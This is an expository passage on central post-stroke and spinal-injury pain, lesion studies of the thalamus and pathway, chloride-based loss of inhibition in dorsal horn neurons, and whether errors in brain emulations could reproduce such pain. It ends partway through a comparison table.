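Surgeons can cause pain without involving the body's nerves by passing a small current through the brain. In the large series of epilepsy patients described earlier, this caused pain at only 1.4% of the sites tested, mostly in and near the posterior insula. Bergeron and colleagues report that the voltage needed to cause pain was lowest at the very back of the insula and rose steadily as the stimulation moved forwards.

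Stimulating the insula usually produced sensations other than pain. About 35% of the responses were painless feelings such as tingling, pulsation, vibration or numbness. In another series, of 25 patients, eight of the 83 responses from the insula were painful, including headache, throat pain and repeated pinpricks. All eight came from the middle of the insula, not the back, so the two series differ on where the painful sites are.

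Stimulating the thalamus also seldom causes pain. Frederick Lenz's group has evoked pain by stimulating the sensory thalamus of awake patients, but only at a minority of sites.

These experiments are the best evidence that activity starting in the brain can be enough to cause pain, without any nociceptor firing. Some people also feel burning during seizures in the same part of the cortex, which supports this conclusion. But the bodies of the patients in the experiments were still sending ordinary signals to their brains, which may have helped the current to produce the pain. The current also caused only brief pain, so the experiments do not show that a damaged brain can sustain pain for years by itself.

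Electrical stimulation of the cortex rarely causes pain. Most abnormal activity in the cortex does not hurt, and whether it does seems to depend on its location and pattern. An electrode also activates thousands of neurons together in a way that normal signals never do, so it may fail to produce patterns that would hurt. The figure of 1.4% therefore doesn't measure how often a defect in the cortex would cause pain.

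### What the evidence supports in each condition

The table shows which of the three claims the evidence supports. "Below-level pain" here means pain below a spinal cord injury that doctors classify as complete.

| Condition | Signals from the body start it | Signals from the body sustain it | Activity in the brain alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenderness after a burn or capsaicin | Yes | Partly; it can last for hours without them | Not shown |
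| Central post-stroke pain in a limb | Probably not; the stroke does | Probably, from one small study | Not shown |
| Below-level pain | Probably not; the injury does | Perhaps, in some patients | Possible, but the cord above the injury may contribute |
| Pain from stimulating the cortex | No | Unlikely | Yes, for brief pain at a few sites |

What starts central post-stroke pain is uncertain. The pain often begins weeks or months after the stroke, and ordinary signals from the affected limb may help sensitize the brain during that time. Nobody has tested this by numbing the limb soon after a stroke and checking whether the pain still develops.

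The evidence on central post-stroke pain does not contradict the evidence on pain after spinal cord injury, because one theory of central pain need not explain both. A stroke in the thalamus usually leaves some of the fibres from the hand intact, so signals from the hand can still drive the pain. After a complete spinal cord injury, the legs may send no signals to the brain, in which case any pain that remains must have another source.

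### Silencing an emulation's nerves

If modellers worry that a faulty emulation is in pain, they could try the equivalent of a nerve block by setting the activity of every simulated sensory fibre to zero. Nobody has done this, and what follows is inferred from the patients. If the emulation copied someone like those in the 2018 study and could feel pain at all, the pain would probably stop while the fibres were silent.

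The pain might not stop if the fault were slightly different. In the earlier example, the nerve block worked when the brain supplied 8 units of drive but not when it supplied 12. An emulation with one connection set too strong could fall on either side of that threshold. If the fault produced strong activity in the posterior insula, as a seizure or an electrode can, blocking the nerves would probably do little.

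If Craig is right that signals about harmless cold inhibit the pain pathway, silencing only some of the nerves could worsen the pain. Silencing every fibre from the body could remove both the inhibition and the signals that drive the pathway, which would keep it inactive. Silencing only the fibres that carry the cold signals would remove the inhibition but leave the drive, as the stroke did in the worked example of his theory.

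How long the signals are missing also matters. The patients in the 2018 study had one numb limb for a short time, but an emulation without any input would have lost the signals from its whole body, possibly for good. *Neurosurgical Treatment of Pain* describes a lasting loss caused by cordotomy, an operation in which surgeons cut the spinothalamic tract, mainly to relieve cancer pain in the lower body. It reports good results, but also that up to 20% of patients develop a new pain about two years later, which doctors attribute to the loss of input.

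Cordotomy is an imperfect model for simulated fibres that stop firing, because cutting a tract also injures the cord. An emulation's neurons would adapt in simulated time, so the real time before pain began would depend on the emulation's speed. At 100 times natural speed, two simulated years would pass in about a week. An emulation with fixed settings could not adapt, so the delayed pain would probably not develop.

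Silencing the simulated nerves briefly is therefore safer than silencing them permanently, and modellers could also use it as a test. They could switch the nerves off and see whether abnormal activity in the thalamus and insula stopped. Unlike an injection of lidocaine, this would block every signal from the nerves and put no drug into the rest of the brain. If the activity continued, its source would be inside the emulated brain or spinal cord.

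## Which lesions lead to pain, how often, and after how long

Central pain can follow a stroke almost anywhere along the spinothalamic tract or its continuation to the cortex, but most people with strokes there never develop it. To find out which lesions lead to pain, researchers compare brain scans of stroke patients with and without it. The results give some idea of how specific a defect has to be to cause pain, at least in a living brain.

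### Strokes in the thalamus

In 2012, Sprenger, Seifert and colleagues, in *Assessing the risk of central post-stroke pain of thalamic origin*, compared ten patients who had thalamic pain with ten who stayed free of pain for at least two years after a thalamic stroke. They outlined each lesion by hand on an MRI scan, then used software to stretch every brain to fit a standard one so that they could compare lesions in brains of different shapes. They flipped the left-sided lesions so that all 20 lay on the same side.

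Damage to the ventral posterior nucleus, the main relay for bodily sensation, was almost as common in the patients without pain (eight of ten) as in those with pain (nine of ten). In nine of the patients with pain, the lesions overlapped further back, in a spot of 3 cubic millimetres on the border between the ventral posterior nucleus and the pulvinar, a large nucleus behind it. None of the pain-free patients had damage at the centre of this spot. The tenth patient with pain had a lesion that stopped just beside it, and felt pain only in the hand. Frederick Lenz's group had earlier found that small electric currents in this area were more likely to cause pain than currents in the core of the sensory thalamus.

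Sprenger and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 81 for the spot, meaning that the odds of damage there were 81 times higher in the patients with pain. If damage at some point affects V₁ of N₁ patients with pain and V₂ of N₂ patients without it, then:

odds ratio = V₁(N₂ − V₂) ÷ ((N₁ − V₁)V₂)

No pain-free patient had damage at the peak, so V₂ was zero and the formula would have divided by zero. The researchers set V₂ to 1, which gives 9 × 9 ÷ (1 × 1) = 81. Even if those had been the real counts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to about 1,500. The researchers had also searched the whole thalamus for the point with the highest ratio, and the ratio at a peak found this way is usually lower in a new sample. The link between this spot and pain is probably real, but 81 is a poor estimate of its strength.

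The patients with pain also had much larger lesions, with a median volume of 954 cubic millimetres against 206. A larger lesion is more likely to cover any given point, so part of the difference at the border may come from size. Sprenger and colleagues acknowledge this bias but still think location matters more, partly because one of their patients had clear thalamic pain after a fairly small stroke.

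*Thalamic sensory strokes with and without pain* (Krause, Brunecker and colleagues, 2012) made a stricter comparison, because all 30 patients had lasting sensory problems on one side of the body after a thalamic stroke. Eighteen of them also had central pain. Both groups had damage in the ventral posterior lateral nucleus, but in the patients with pain it reached further back, lower and further to the side, into the part of the nucleus where spinothalamic fibres end.

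Vartiainen, Perchet and colleagues (2016), in *Thalamic pain*, studied 42 people with thalamic strokes, 31 of whom had pain. The lesions converged on the front part of the pulvinar in people with pain and on the ventral posterior lateral nucleus in the others. Tests of the spinothalamic system, such as the brain's response to a painful laser pulse, also distinguished the groups, but tests of touch and position sense did not.

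All three studies therefore place the lesions most likely to cause pain towards the back of the sensory thalamus, but they do not settle why damage there has this effect. Vartiainen and colleagues regard the front of the pulvinar as a major target of spinothalamic fibres, so a stroke there would cut off pain and temperature signals. Lemos and colleagues say that the pulvinar receives no such fibres and instead helps distant areas of cortex to communicate. On their account, damage to it could cause pain by disturbing the timing of activity across the cortex.

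The scans also bear on Craig's theory, in which the lost cold signals pass through the disputed nucleus VMpo. In Krause and colleagues' study, only three of the 18 patients with pain had any damage to VMpo. Three others had lesions mainly in the front of the pulvinar, with no damage to VMpo or the ventral posterior lateral nucleus. Kim, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) tested directly whether a lesion must reach VMpo in *Lesions Limited to the Human Thalamic Principal Somatosensory Nucleus*. They found lost cold sensation and central pain in patients whose small strokes had apparently missed it.

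This evidence counts against VMpo being necessary, but it depends on fitting scans to an atlas very precisely. Standard atlases do not include VMpo, and Craig's group places it close to the border where the lesions of Sprenger's patients overlapped. An error of a millimetre or two could put a lesion on the wrong side of that border.

### Strokes elsewhere in the pathway

Karoam, Bruss and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *Neuroanatomy and lesion networks of central poststroke pain*, which covers the whole brain in 72 patients with central pain and 123 stroke patients without pain. To reduce the risk of mistaking chance for a result, they drew the route that pain signals take from the brainstem to the cortex, including the white matter in between, before looking at the lesions. For the same reason, they used one set of patients to find a pattern and another to check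 it.

Lesions overlapped this route more in patients with central pain than in patients without it. The researchers then searched for the places where damage was most closely linked to pain, and found the rear of the sensory thalamus and the white matter beside it, mostly within the route they had drawn.

Karoam and colleagues also estimated which other regions the damaged places normally connect to. Unexpectedly, these included parts of the motor cortex that lie between the areas for the foot, hand and mouth and seem to help coordinate whole-body movements. This finding describes the connections of the damaged tissue, so it does not show that the motor cortex produces the pain.

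Lemos, Faillenot and colleagues (2021) had already found that central pain often involves a cut in the white matter between the thalamus and the cortex. Strokes that caused no pain, or only pain from joints and muscles, did not show the same pattern. A brain can therefore have an intact thalamus and cortex and still have the kind of damage that leads to central pain.

The pathway ends mainly in the posterior insula and the neighbouring medial operculum. According to *The posterior insular-opercular region and the search of a primary cortex*, this area also handles temperature, sensations from the internal organs and the gentle touch that C fibres carry.

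Strokes in this area can cause a distinctive form of central pain. In *Operculo-insular pain (parasylvian pain)*, Garcia-Larrea, Perchet and colleagues (2010) found, among 270 patients with abnormal bodily sensation, five who had central pain and had lost only their sense of temperature and pain. The strokes had spared the separate pathway that carries touch and position sense. Patients with thalamic pain usually lose both kinds of sensation, according to Sprenger and colleagues. The fibres of the two pathways run close together in the thalamus, so one small stroke can easily damage both.

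Most of the 270 patients had other kinds of damage, so five out of 270 is not the risk of pain after an insular stroke.

Strokes in other areas that may contribute to the experience of pain do not seem to cause central pain. The anterior cingulate cortex, for example, is active in scans of people who receive painful stimuli, but Lemos and colleagues found too little evidence that patients with central pain have lesions there.

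### How often a stroke in the pathway hurts

The pooled estimate given earlier was that 11% of stroke patients develop central pain, but the risk depends on where the stroke is, as the table shows.

| Stroke | Share of patients who develop central pain |
|---|---|
| Any site | About 11% |
| Any site, with loss of sensation | Up to 18% |
| Lateral medulla (outer part of the lowest section of the brainstem) | 25% of 63 patients |
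| Thalamus, higher estimates | 25% to 33% |
| Thalamus, lower estimate | About 7% |

The two estimates for the thalamus are hard to reconcile. Berati and colleagues give 25% to 33%, while Sprenger and colleagues give about 7% for strokes confined to the thalamus, and both cite studies by Bogousslavsky and by Andersen. The estimates may cover different groups of patients. *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* reports pain after up to 25% of strokes that damage the ventral posterior nuclei, and the rate should be lower if the count includes strokes at the front of the thalamus, which rarely lead to pain.

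Even by the highest of these figures, two thirds of patients with a thalamic stroke do not develop central pain. Loss of sensation does not explain who does, since 12 of the patients studied by Krause and colleagues had lasting sensory problems but no pain. Other characteristics are of little help in predicting it. The review of emergency care reports that right-sided thalamic strokes lead to central pain more often, but Sprenger and colleagues found that earlier studies disagreed about side, age and sex.

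Thalamic lesions are more likely to cause central pain, but most patients with central pain have lesions elsewhere, as Canavero and Bonicalzi note in *Central Pain Syndrome*. Gulati and colleagues found that the patients with central pain in their cohort most often had strokes in the territory of the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the outer surface of the brain, followed by thalamic strokes.

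Strokes outside the thalamus cause more cases of central pain because they are much more common, even though each is less likely to cause it. For example, if 50 of 1,000 strokes were in the thalamus, and a quarter of these led to central pain compared with 10% of the others, the thalamic strokes would produce about 12 cases and the others 95.

The same reasoning applies to types of stroke. Blocked vessels cause about 85% of all strokes in many countries, so if blockages and bleeds carried the same risk of central pain, about 85% of pain cases would follow a blockage. Mohanan and colleagues report almost that split, with 86.1% of cases following a blockage and 13.9% a bleed, which is weak evidence for the higher incidence after blockages that they describe.

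How well a scan can predict pain also depends on how common pain is among the patients scanned. Suppose 90% of the patients who will develop thalamic pain have damage at the spot Sprenger and colleagues identified, and 10% of the others do. If 250 of 1,000 patients with thalamic strokes will develop pain, 225 of those 250 have the damage, as do 75 of the other 750, so three quarters of the patients with the damage will develop pain. If only 70 of the 1,000 will develop pain, 63 of those 70 have the damage, as do 93 of the other 930, and the proportion falls to 40%.

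Vartiainen and colleagues built a model that combined the location of the lesion with tests of the spinothalamic system. Of the patients it classified as having pain, 87% did. But 74% of the sample had pain, so predicting pain for everybody would have been right 74% of the time. In an ordinary hospital, where far fewer patients have central pain, a much larger share of the model's positive results would be false.

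### Whether part of the pathway has to survive

Several accounts of central pain require some fibres to survive, because a sensitized or disinhibited neuron still needs a signal. In the worked example of Craig's theory, the pain channel had a drive of 20 and a threshold of 10, so its output rose to 10 when a stroke removed the inhibition. If the stroke also removes 40% of the drive, the output is 2, and if it removes half or more, the channel is silent. A stroke could therefore cause pain when a larger one in the same place would cause none.

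Strokes in the lateral medulla give some support to this idea. Many patients with these strokes have pain in the face on the same side as the stroke, especially around the eye and in the cheek, and some also have pain in the limbs on the opposite side. Sensation on the other side of the face depends on fibres that run through the inner part of the medulla. Lemos and colleagues describe a study in which patients with central pain had normal sensation on that side of the face, so the stroke had probably spared those fibres.

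A network of neurons next to them receives many spinothalamic signals and passes these signals to the thalamus by a more diffuse route. Lemos and colleagues infer that pain follows when a stroke cuts the main tract in the outer medulla but leaves the diffuse route working. The inference is indirect because the study tested the face to learn about neighbouring fibres that serve the body.

Evidence is mixed on how the size of a thalamic lesion affects the chance of central pain. Sprenger and colleagues cite reports from the 1970s that central pain is rare after large thalamic strokes, which would make sense if the pain depends on surviving fibres. But in their own study, lesions were more than four times as large in patients with pain as in those without. These findings could both be true if a lesion that causes pain has to be large enough to reach the back of the sensory thalamus but small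 enough to leave some signals intact. However, Lemos and colleagues show scans of patients with central pain whose strokes had destroyed most of one thalamus, or nearly all the cortex that the middle cerebral artery supplies. Surviving fibres may make pain more likely, but these cases make it doubtful that much of the pathway has to survive.

A few patients have lost their central pain after a second lesion. Soria and Fine (1991), in *Disappearance of thalamic pain after parietal subcortical stroke*, described one whose pain went away after a new stroke in the white matter beneath the parietal cortex. Helmchen, Lindig and colleagues (2002) reported another whose thalamic pain disappeared after a lesion of the parietal lobe. The pain in these patients must have depended on both the first lesion and tissue that the second lesion destroyed or disconnected.

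These are single cases, and doctors are much more likely to publish a surprising recovery than a second stroke that changed nothing. They don't establish a simple rule about which tissue to remove, because strokes in parts of the parietal lobe can also cause central pain. But they suggest that a second defect can reduce the pain caused by the first. The same could be true of an emulation, so a modeller could not work out whether it was in pain by adding up its faults.

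### Why the pain often comes late

The pain began with the stroke in three of Sprenger's ten patients, and between 15 days and 36 months later in the other seven. *The Management of Poststroke Thalamic Pain* reports a similar pattern, with up to 40% of cases starting within a month, over 40% between one month and a year, and some between one and six years. *Central Post-Stroke Pain* mentions cases that began as late as ten years after the stroke. When pain starts that late, an unnoticed second stroke or another illness could plausibly be the cause instead.

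Since the stroke destroys tissue within hours or days, something else has to change before the late pain begins. Surviving neurons may form new connections or strengthen old ones, so that signals take abnormal routes. Lemos and colleagues favour this kind of explanation because central pain usually develops gradually. Neurons may also become more excitable, as they did in the mice whose cortical activity rose above normal within two weeks of a spinal injury. Inflammation around the lesion could contribute to either process. These changes would probably overlap, and nobody has followed them closely in patients between the stroke and the start of the pain.

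Researchers can observe this interval in animals. Nagasaka, Takashima and colleagues (2017), in *Late-onset hypersensitivity after a lesion in the ventral posterolateral nucleus*, used macaques, whose thalamus is much closer to a human's than a rodent's is. They located the nucleus with MRI and by recording from neurons while touching the animal. They then injected collagenase, an enzyme that breaks down the walls of blood vessels, to cause a small bleed. Most of the damage stayed within the nucleus.

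The monkeys' behaviour changed several weeks after the lesion, and Nagasaka and colleagues interpreted the change as allodynia to touch and hyperalgesia to heat. Many patients have a similar delay. The experiment also suggests that one small lesion can be enough to cause this hypersensitivity, but it cannot show whether the monkeys had the constant burning pain that patients describe.

The mice that Fan and colleagues studied became hypersensitive much sooner, on the third day. The researchers had injected kainate, which overexcites neurons until they die but mostly spares fibres that only pass through the area. After 48 hours, many neurons in the target area had died and the microglia, the brain's immune cells, had changed shape in a way that indicates inflammation. The inflammation therefore came before the hypersensitivity, but this is weak evidence that it was the cause, since almost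 any brain injury provokes inflammation. To test this, researchers would have to block the inflammation and see whether the mice still became hypersensitive.

The gap between three days and several weeks may be due to the difference in species or in the kind of injury. Kainate makes neurons fire intensely before it kills them, and this firing might itself sensitize the neurons that receive their signals. A blocked artery would not cause the same firing, so the macaque experiment is probably the better guide to what happens after a human stroke.

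If the brain needs weeks to develop the pain, doctors might be able to prevent it. In a trial by Lampl and colleagues, 39 patients with recent strokes in the sensory thalamus took either a placebo or amitriptyline, an antidepressant also used for nerve pain. Seven of the 39 developed central pain, at similar rates in the two groups. Berati and colleagues think the trial was too small to detect a benefit. To show reliably that a drug cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 patients in each group. They would need fewer if they used scans to select the patients at highest risk.

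### What an emulation would inherit

The delay suggests that an emulation's risk of pain would depend on when the brain was scanned and whether the emulation can change. This is an inference from patients and animals, and it assumes that an emulation can feel pain.

An emulation with fixed settings could not adapt, so an omission like the macaques' lesion would probably not cause delayed pain. The emulation could still have the kind of pain that some patients feel from the day of the stroke. A scan of someone who already has central pain would copy the later changes along with the lesion, so an emulation made from it could be in pain from the start.

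A scan taken between the stroke and the start of the pain is the hardest case to judge. The person feels nothing wrong, and at first the emulation wouldn't either. If the emulation could change, it might later develop the pain, as the person might. Modellers would learn little from finding no distress in a simulated day of testing, since the macaques took several weeks to become hypersensitive and one of Sprenger's patients took three years to develop pain.

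## Would the errors of an emulation resemble the defects that cause pain?

Central pain follows damage to a particular pathway. An emulation's errors will come from whatever its makers could not measure, so how closely those errors resemble that damage depends partly on what the makers can copy from a brain.

### What researchers have emulated so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) found meaningful progress only in small animals. Models of the worm *C. elegans* combine its nervous system with a simulated body and environment and reproduce basic behaviours. For mice and humans, researchers have shown only that parts of the approach can work.

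Maps of mammalian brains are still small. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece, from the temporal cortex, is about the same size and makes up less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Neither piece includes any of the spinal cord or thalamus.

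Tracing is getting cheaper, though. Each neuron cost an estimated $16,500 to trace in the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The Asimov Press essay, whose author also worked on the 2025 survey, estimates that mapping a whole mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million. The author also expects a human brain to run on a computer within a few decades, but that is much less certain because a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

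In *A synaptic wiring diagram underlying modality-specific ascending pathways*, Xiang, Khajeh and colleagues (2026) used electron microscopy to map how sensory fibres connect to the output neurons of the mouse dorsal horn, a part of the spinal cord that matters for pain. Nociceptors connect directly to one group of layer I output neurons, and fibres that respond to cold connect directly to another. Touch and itch signals pass through a network of intermediate neurons before they reach a separate group of output neurons. These findings fit Craig's division of layer I into COLD and HPC cells, which he based partly on recordings from cats. The map does not test his theory of central pain, because he thought cold signals inhibit the pain pathway somewhere above the spinal cord.

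A map like this could help modellers find wiring errors. If touch signals normally reach pain neurons by an indirect route, a touch fibre that ends directly on a pain neuron, as in the earlier example of a miswired emulation, would look suspicious, and modellers could check the original images. Errors in connection strength would be much harder to find, because the images give little information about strength.

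### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscopy shows where synapses are, but very little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors detect it or how the neuron's ion channels are distributed. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that these details determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. There are hundreds of them, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction. An accurate emulation may also need to include ion concentrations and the rules by which synapses change, but nobody knows which details are essential.

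Many of these missing details also change in people or animals with pain. Synapses strengthen in central sensitization, and thalamic neurons in rats with spinal injuries make more of one type of sodium channel. The brain's system for turning nociceptive signals up or down uses opioids, which act as neuromodulators. The rules for changing synapses affect whether a sensitized neuron recovers. So modellers would have to estimate many of the settings that can cause pain when set wrongly.

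But wrong estimates could also prevent pain. A scan might record only the wiring of a patient whose pain comes from sensitized neurons. If modellers then fill in the rest with values typical of a healthy person, the emulation might have no pain, because the defect was not in the wiring. This is an inference, and it would not apply to a patient whose pain comes mainly from a severed tract.

Modellers could also confuse excitation with inhibition, since they may have to guess which transmitter a neuron releases. In the worked example of disinhibition, deleting the 15 units of inhibition raised the pain channel's output to 10. If the modellers mistake the inhibitory neurons for excitatory ones, those 15 units add to the 20 units of drive, and the output is 25. If they treat the source of the drive as inhibitory, the channel is silent.

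Newer methods may reduce this problem. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can show its synapses, preserves molecular labels that help identify the type and properties of each connection. Researchers can also adjust a model until its activity matches recordings from a living brain. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and recordings from people cover only tiny areas. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning how structure predicts function in small animals and applying the results to mammals.

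### Chloride and the reversal of inhibition

The transmitters GABA and glycine usually inhibit neurons by opening channels that let chloride through. Their effect depends on the reversal potential, the voltage at which the flow through the channels stops. Opening the channels pulls the neuron's voltage towards this value:

pull = reversal potential − the neuron's voltage

If the neuron is at −65 millivolts (mV) and the reversal potential is −70 mV, the pull is −5 mV, which moves the neuron away from firing. If the reversal potential changes to −50 mV, the pull becomes +15 mV, and the same transmitter excites the neuron even though no connection has changed.

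The reversal potential depends mainly on how much chloride is inside the neuron. If chloride were the only ion passing through the channels, the Nernst equation would give the reversal potential at body temperature as:

reversal potential = −61.5 mV × log₁₀(chloride outside ÷ chloride inside)

With a typical chloride concentration of 120 millimoles per litre outside the cell, a reversal potential of −70 mV requires about 8.7 millimoles per litre inside, and −50 mV requires about 18.5. Roughly doubling the chloride inside is therefore enough to turn the inhibition in this example into excitation. An electron microscope image does not show this concentration.

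A protein called KCC2 normally keeps chloride low inside spinal neurons by moving it out of the cell. In 2003 Coull and colleagues found that layer I neurons had less KCC2 after a peripheral nerve injury. According to *Ionic Plasticity*, a review of similar changes in the brain and spinal cord, this shifted the balance of chloride so far that normally inhibitory currents became excitatory. When Coull's team blocked KCC2 or reduced its production, animals responded to weaker nociceptive stimuli.

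Changing one setting was enough to make animals hypersensitive, which is some of the best evidence that a miscalibrated emulation could resemble a disorder that causes pain. But these animals had a peripheral nerve injury or a blocked protein, not a stroke, and their responses were only indirect evidence of pain.

Coull and colleagues also traced the loss of KCC2 to a signal from microglia. An emulation that contained only neurons could not develop the fault this way, but modellers could still introduce it by setting the wrong chloride concentration.

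### How much inhibition has to change

In *Reduction of anion reversal potential subverts the inhibitory control of firing rate*, Prescott, Sejnowski and De Koninck (2006) modeled a layer I neuron to calculate how large the shift has to be. The model had a cell body, 60 dendritic compartments and an axon, and received random excitatory and inhibitory input. They raised the anion reversal potential from −70 to −45 mV in steps of 5 mV and measured how often the neuron fired.

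At −70 mV, inhibitory input arriving at half the rate of excitatory input reduced the neuron's firing to about 60% of its uninhibited rate. At −65 and −60 mV, it reduced firing less. At −55 mV, it had little effect on the firing rate, and at −50 and −45 mV, it made the neuron fire more. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the neuron's firing properties, although one type of neuron kept some inhibition until about −50 mV.

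By the Nernst calculation above, a shift in the chloride reversal potential from −70 to −55 mV requires about 75% more chloride inside the neuron. An emulation that set chloride too high by that amount could therefore have almost no working inhibition in these neurons, even if all its inhibitory synapses were correct.

The loss of inhibition at −55 mV is surprising, because open chloride channels should still inhibit a neuron by letting some of the excitatory current leak away, an effect called shunting. Suppose a neuron's resting channels pull its voltage towards −65 mV with a strength of 1, excitatory channels pull it towards 0 mV with a strength of 0.5, and inhibitory channels pull it towards the reversal potential with a strength of 1. The voltage settles at the average of these three values, weighted by strength. The model neuron that Prescott and colleagues used fires at about −49 mV.

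| Inhibitory input | Voltage the neuron settles at | Above −49 mV? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −43 mV | Yes |
| Reversal potential −70 mV | −54 mV | No |
| Reversal potential −60 mV | −50 mV | No |
| Reversal potential −55 mV | −48 mV | Yes |
| Reversal potential −50 mV | −46 mV | Yes |

In this example the inhibitory input lowers the voltage in every case, but open channels also let the neuron recharge faster after each spike. Prescott and colleagues found that faster recharging has little effect while the average voltage is below the threshold, because the neuron then fires only when its input happens to fluctuate upwards. Once the average is above the threshold, faster recharging cancels the effect of the lower voltage and can even increase firing.

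The nervous system might compensate by sending more inhibitory signals. In the model, this worked at a reversal potential of −60 mV if the ratio of inhibitory to excitatory input rose from 0.5 to 1.2. At −55 mV, even a ratio of 2 was not enough. Stronger compensation made failure more sudden. With a ratio of 4, moving the reversal potential from −55 to −50 mV raised firing from 47% to 128% of the uninhibited rate. With a ratio of 0.5, the same change raised it only from 101% to 113%. An emulation that copied a heavily compensated circuit could therefore seem normal until someone made a small adjustment to it.

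A uniform error in chloride would affect some neurons more than others. According to *Excitatory neurons are more disinhibited than inhibitory neurons by chloride dysregulation*, a study of rats, excitatory neurons in the dorsal horn depend more on inhibition than inhibitory neurons do, and so lose more of it when chloride balance fails. If modellers gave every neuron in the dorsal horn the same excessive chloride concentration, excitation would probably increase overall. A uniform error can therefore be harmful, even though halving every connection silenced the pain channel in the earlier example.

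A model as simple as the 2024 fly model could not reproduce this reversal, because each of its connections is permanently excitatory or inhibitory. An emulation could go wrong in this way only if it included chloride or something equivalent, so adding detail can make new kinds of fault possible.

### Models of the pain circuit

Other models cover a whole network in the dorsal horn. Melzack and Wall suggested in 1965 that this network works like a gate, in which the balance of excitation and inhibition determines how much of the signal reaches the brain. In *Reduction in inhibitory control is sufficient to generate hyperalgesia*, Sousa, Szucs and Aguiar (2013) found that reducing inhibition in a network of spiking neurons was enough to exaggerate its response to painful stimuli.

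Medlock, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Multiscale Computer Model of the Spinal Dorsal Horn*, built a more detailed network from the known types of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They knew roughly which types connect but not how strongly, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to find connection strengths that made the output neurons fire at realistic rates in response to pressure on the skin. The published code, *Spinal Dorsal Horn Network Model* (Medlock and Sekiguchi, 2022), represents the input with three types of fibre, including touch fibres and C fibres.

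When the researchers reduced the model's inhibition and removed particular types of neuron, the output changed much as it does in experiments on real spinal cords. This suggests that a model with reasonable wiring and tuned connection strengths can reproduce some effects of a defect that it was not tuned to match.

Medlock and colleagues also found that different sets of strengths produced the same output. Suppose one version of a circuit gives an output neuron 12 units of excitation and 4 of inhibition, and another version gives it 30 and 22. Both have an output of 8, so a recording of the output could not distinguish them. If a fault halves the inhibition, the first version's output rises to 10 and the second's to 19. Two emulations could therefore pass the same test but respond very differently to the same error. Medlock and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why real circuits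 respond differently to the same injury.

The test might also miss a fault. Medlock and colleagues tuned their model with pressure on the skin, but many patients with central pain are most sensitive to cold. Modellers who tested an emulated spinal cord only with pressure might not notice that it responded wrongly to cold.

*Network model of nociceptive processing in the superficial spinal dorsal horn* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes another network, which includes the route from touch fibres to pain neurons that a loss of inhibition can open. An emulation with too little inhibition could therefore have allodynia even if none of its touch fibres were misrouted.

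Faults in the input can also change a circuit's output. In *A Computational Model for Pain Processing in the Dorsal Horn*, Crodelle and Maia (2021) distorted the signals in a model's sensory fibres as nerve damage might, by delaying some spikes and blocking others. The network's response depended strongly on the type of distortion and on whether it affected touch fibres or nociceptors. In an emulation, similar distortions could come from the software that replaces the body.

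Some recent models are more abstract. *A recurrent neural network model of chronic pain development and recovery* (Huang, Marmor and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a network of connected units to study how pain persists and resolves. Such models may help explain chronic pain, but they do not copy a particular person's neurons.

Activity in any of these models is not evidence that the model feels pain. Prescott and colleagues explicitly assume that firing in layer I neurons corresponds to pain. That assumption is reasonable for an animal whose neurons are connected to a working brain, but their model is a single neuron. Even someone who thinks the right computation is enough to produce feeling would not expect a model of one neuron, or of a small part of the spinal cord, to feel anything.

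### A pain pathway grown from human cells

A group led by Sergiu Pasca at Stanford has also built a version of the pain pathway from living tissue. They turned skin cells from volunteers into stem cells and grew them into organoids that resemble the sensory ganglia beside the spinal cord, the dorsal horn, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain*, reports that the researchers placed the four organoids in a row, and that after about 100 days the organoids had fused into an assembloid, a chain about a centimetre long with nearly 4 million cells.

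Waves of activity began to travel through the chain from the sensory organoid to the cortical one. Capsaicin set off more waves. The researchers had not designed the connections in detail. Pasca said the cells found one another and connected once the team put the organoids together.

The group then changed one sodium channel, Nav1.7, which is common in peripheral sensory neurons but scarce elsewhere. One variant of the channel causes extreme pain, and people whose channel does not work cannot feel pain. The group's paper, *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*, reports that the pain-causing variant made activity across the assembloid excessively synchronized, while losing the channel disrupted its synchrony. Opposite errors in the same channel therefore had opposite effects on the network, as they do in patients.

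Without the channel, the sensory neurons still fired when the researchers added a pain-causing chemical, but they no longer set off coordinated waves in the rest of the chain. Modellers who checked only how often each neuron fired might overlook such a fault. Timing also seems to matter in living animals. *Synchronized activity of sensory neurons initiates cortical synchrony* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) linked synchronized firing in sensory neurons to synchrony in the cortex in a model of neuropathic pain.

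Nav1.7 is not a good model for central pain because the fault is in the peripheral neurons that start the signal. The experiment is still relevant to emulations because it shows that a small change at the first stage can alter activity at the last.

Pasca says that the assembloid does not feel pain. It transmits signals but lacks the parts of the brain that would have to process them before they could be felt as unpleasant. It also resembles an early stage of fetal development. Bannister, a researcher quoted in The Scientist, said that assembloids "cannot model the pain experience". According to the article, this one also lacks the pathway from the brain back to the spinal cord.

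Both explanations depend on missing parts and would weaken if researchers added them. The same applies to a partial emulation of these four stages. The synchrony does not help settle whether there is any feeling, since Pasca's group observed it in tissue they believe feels nothing.

### Which errors resemble which conditions

The table compares four kinds of error with the conditions they most resemble, and gives a similar error that would probably silence the pathway. The comparisons are inferred from patients, animals and models, and they concern activity, not felt pain.

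| Error in the emulation | Condition it resembles | Error that would silence the pathway instead |
|---|---|---|
| Lost inhibition, such as a missing cold channel or too much chloride inside neurons | Pain from mild cold after a stroke, or allodynia after a nerve injury | Inhibition that is too strong, or excitatory neurons treated as inhibitory |
| Excess gain, such as a threshold that is too low | Central sensitization, with allodynia and hyperalgesia | A threshold so high that even a burn produces no output |
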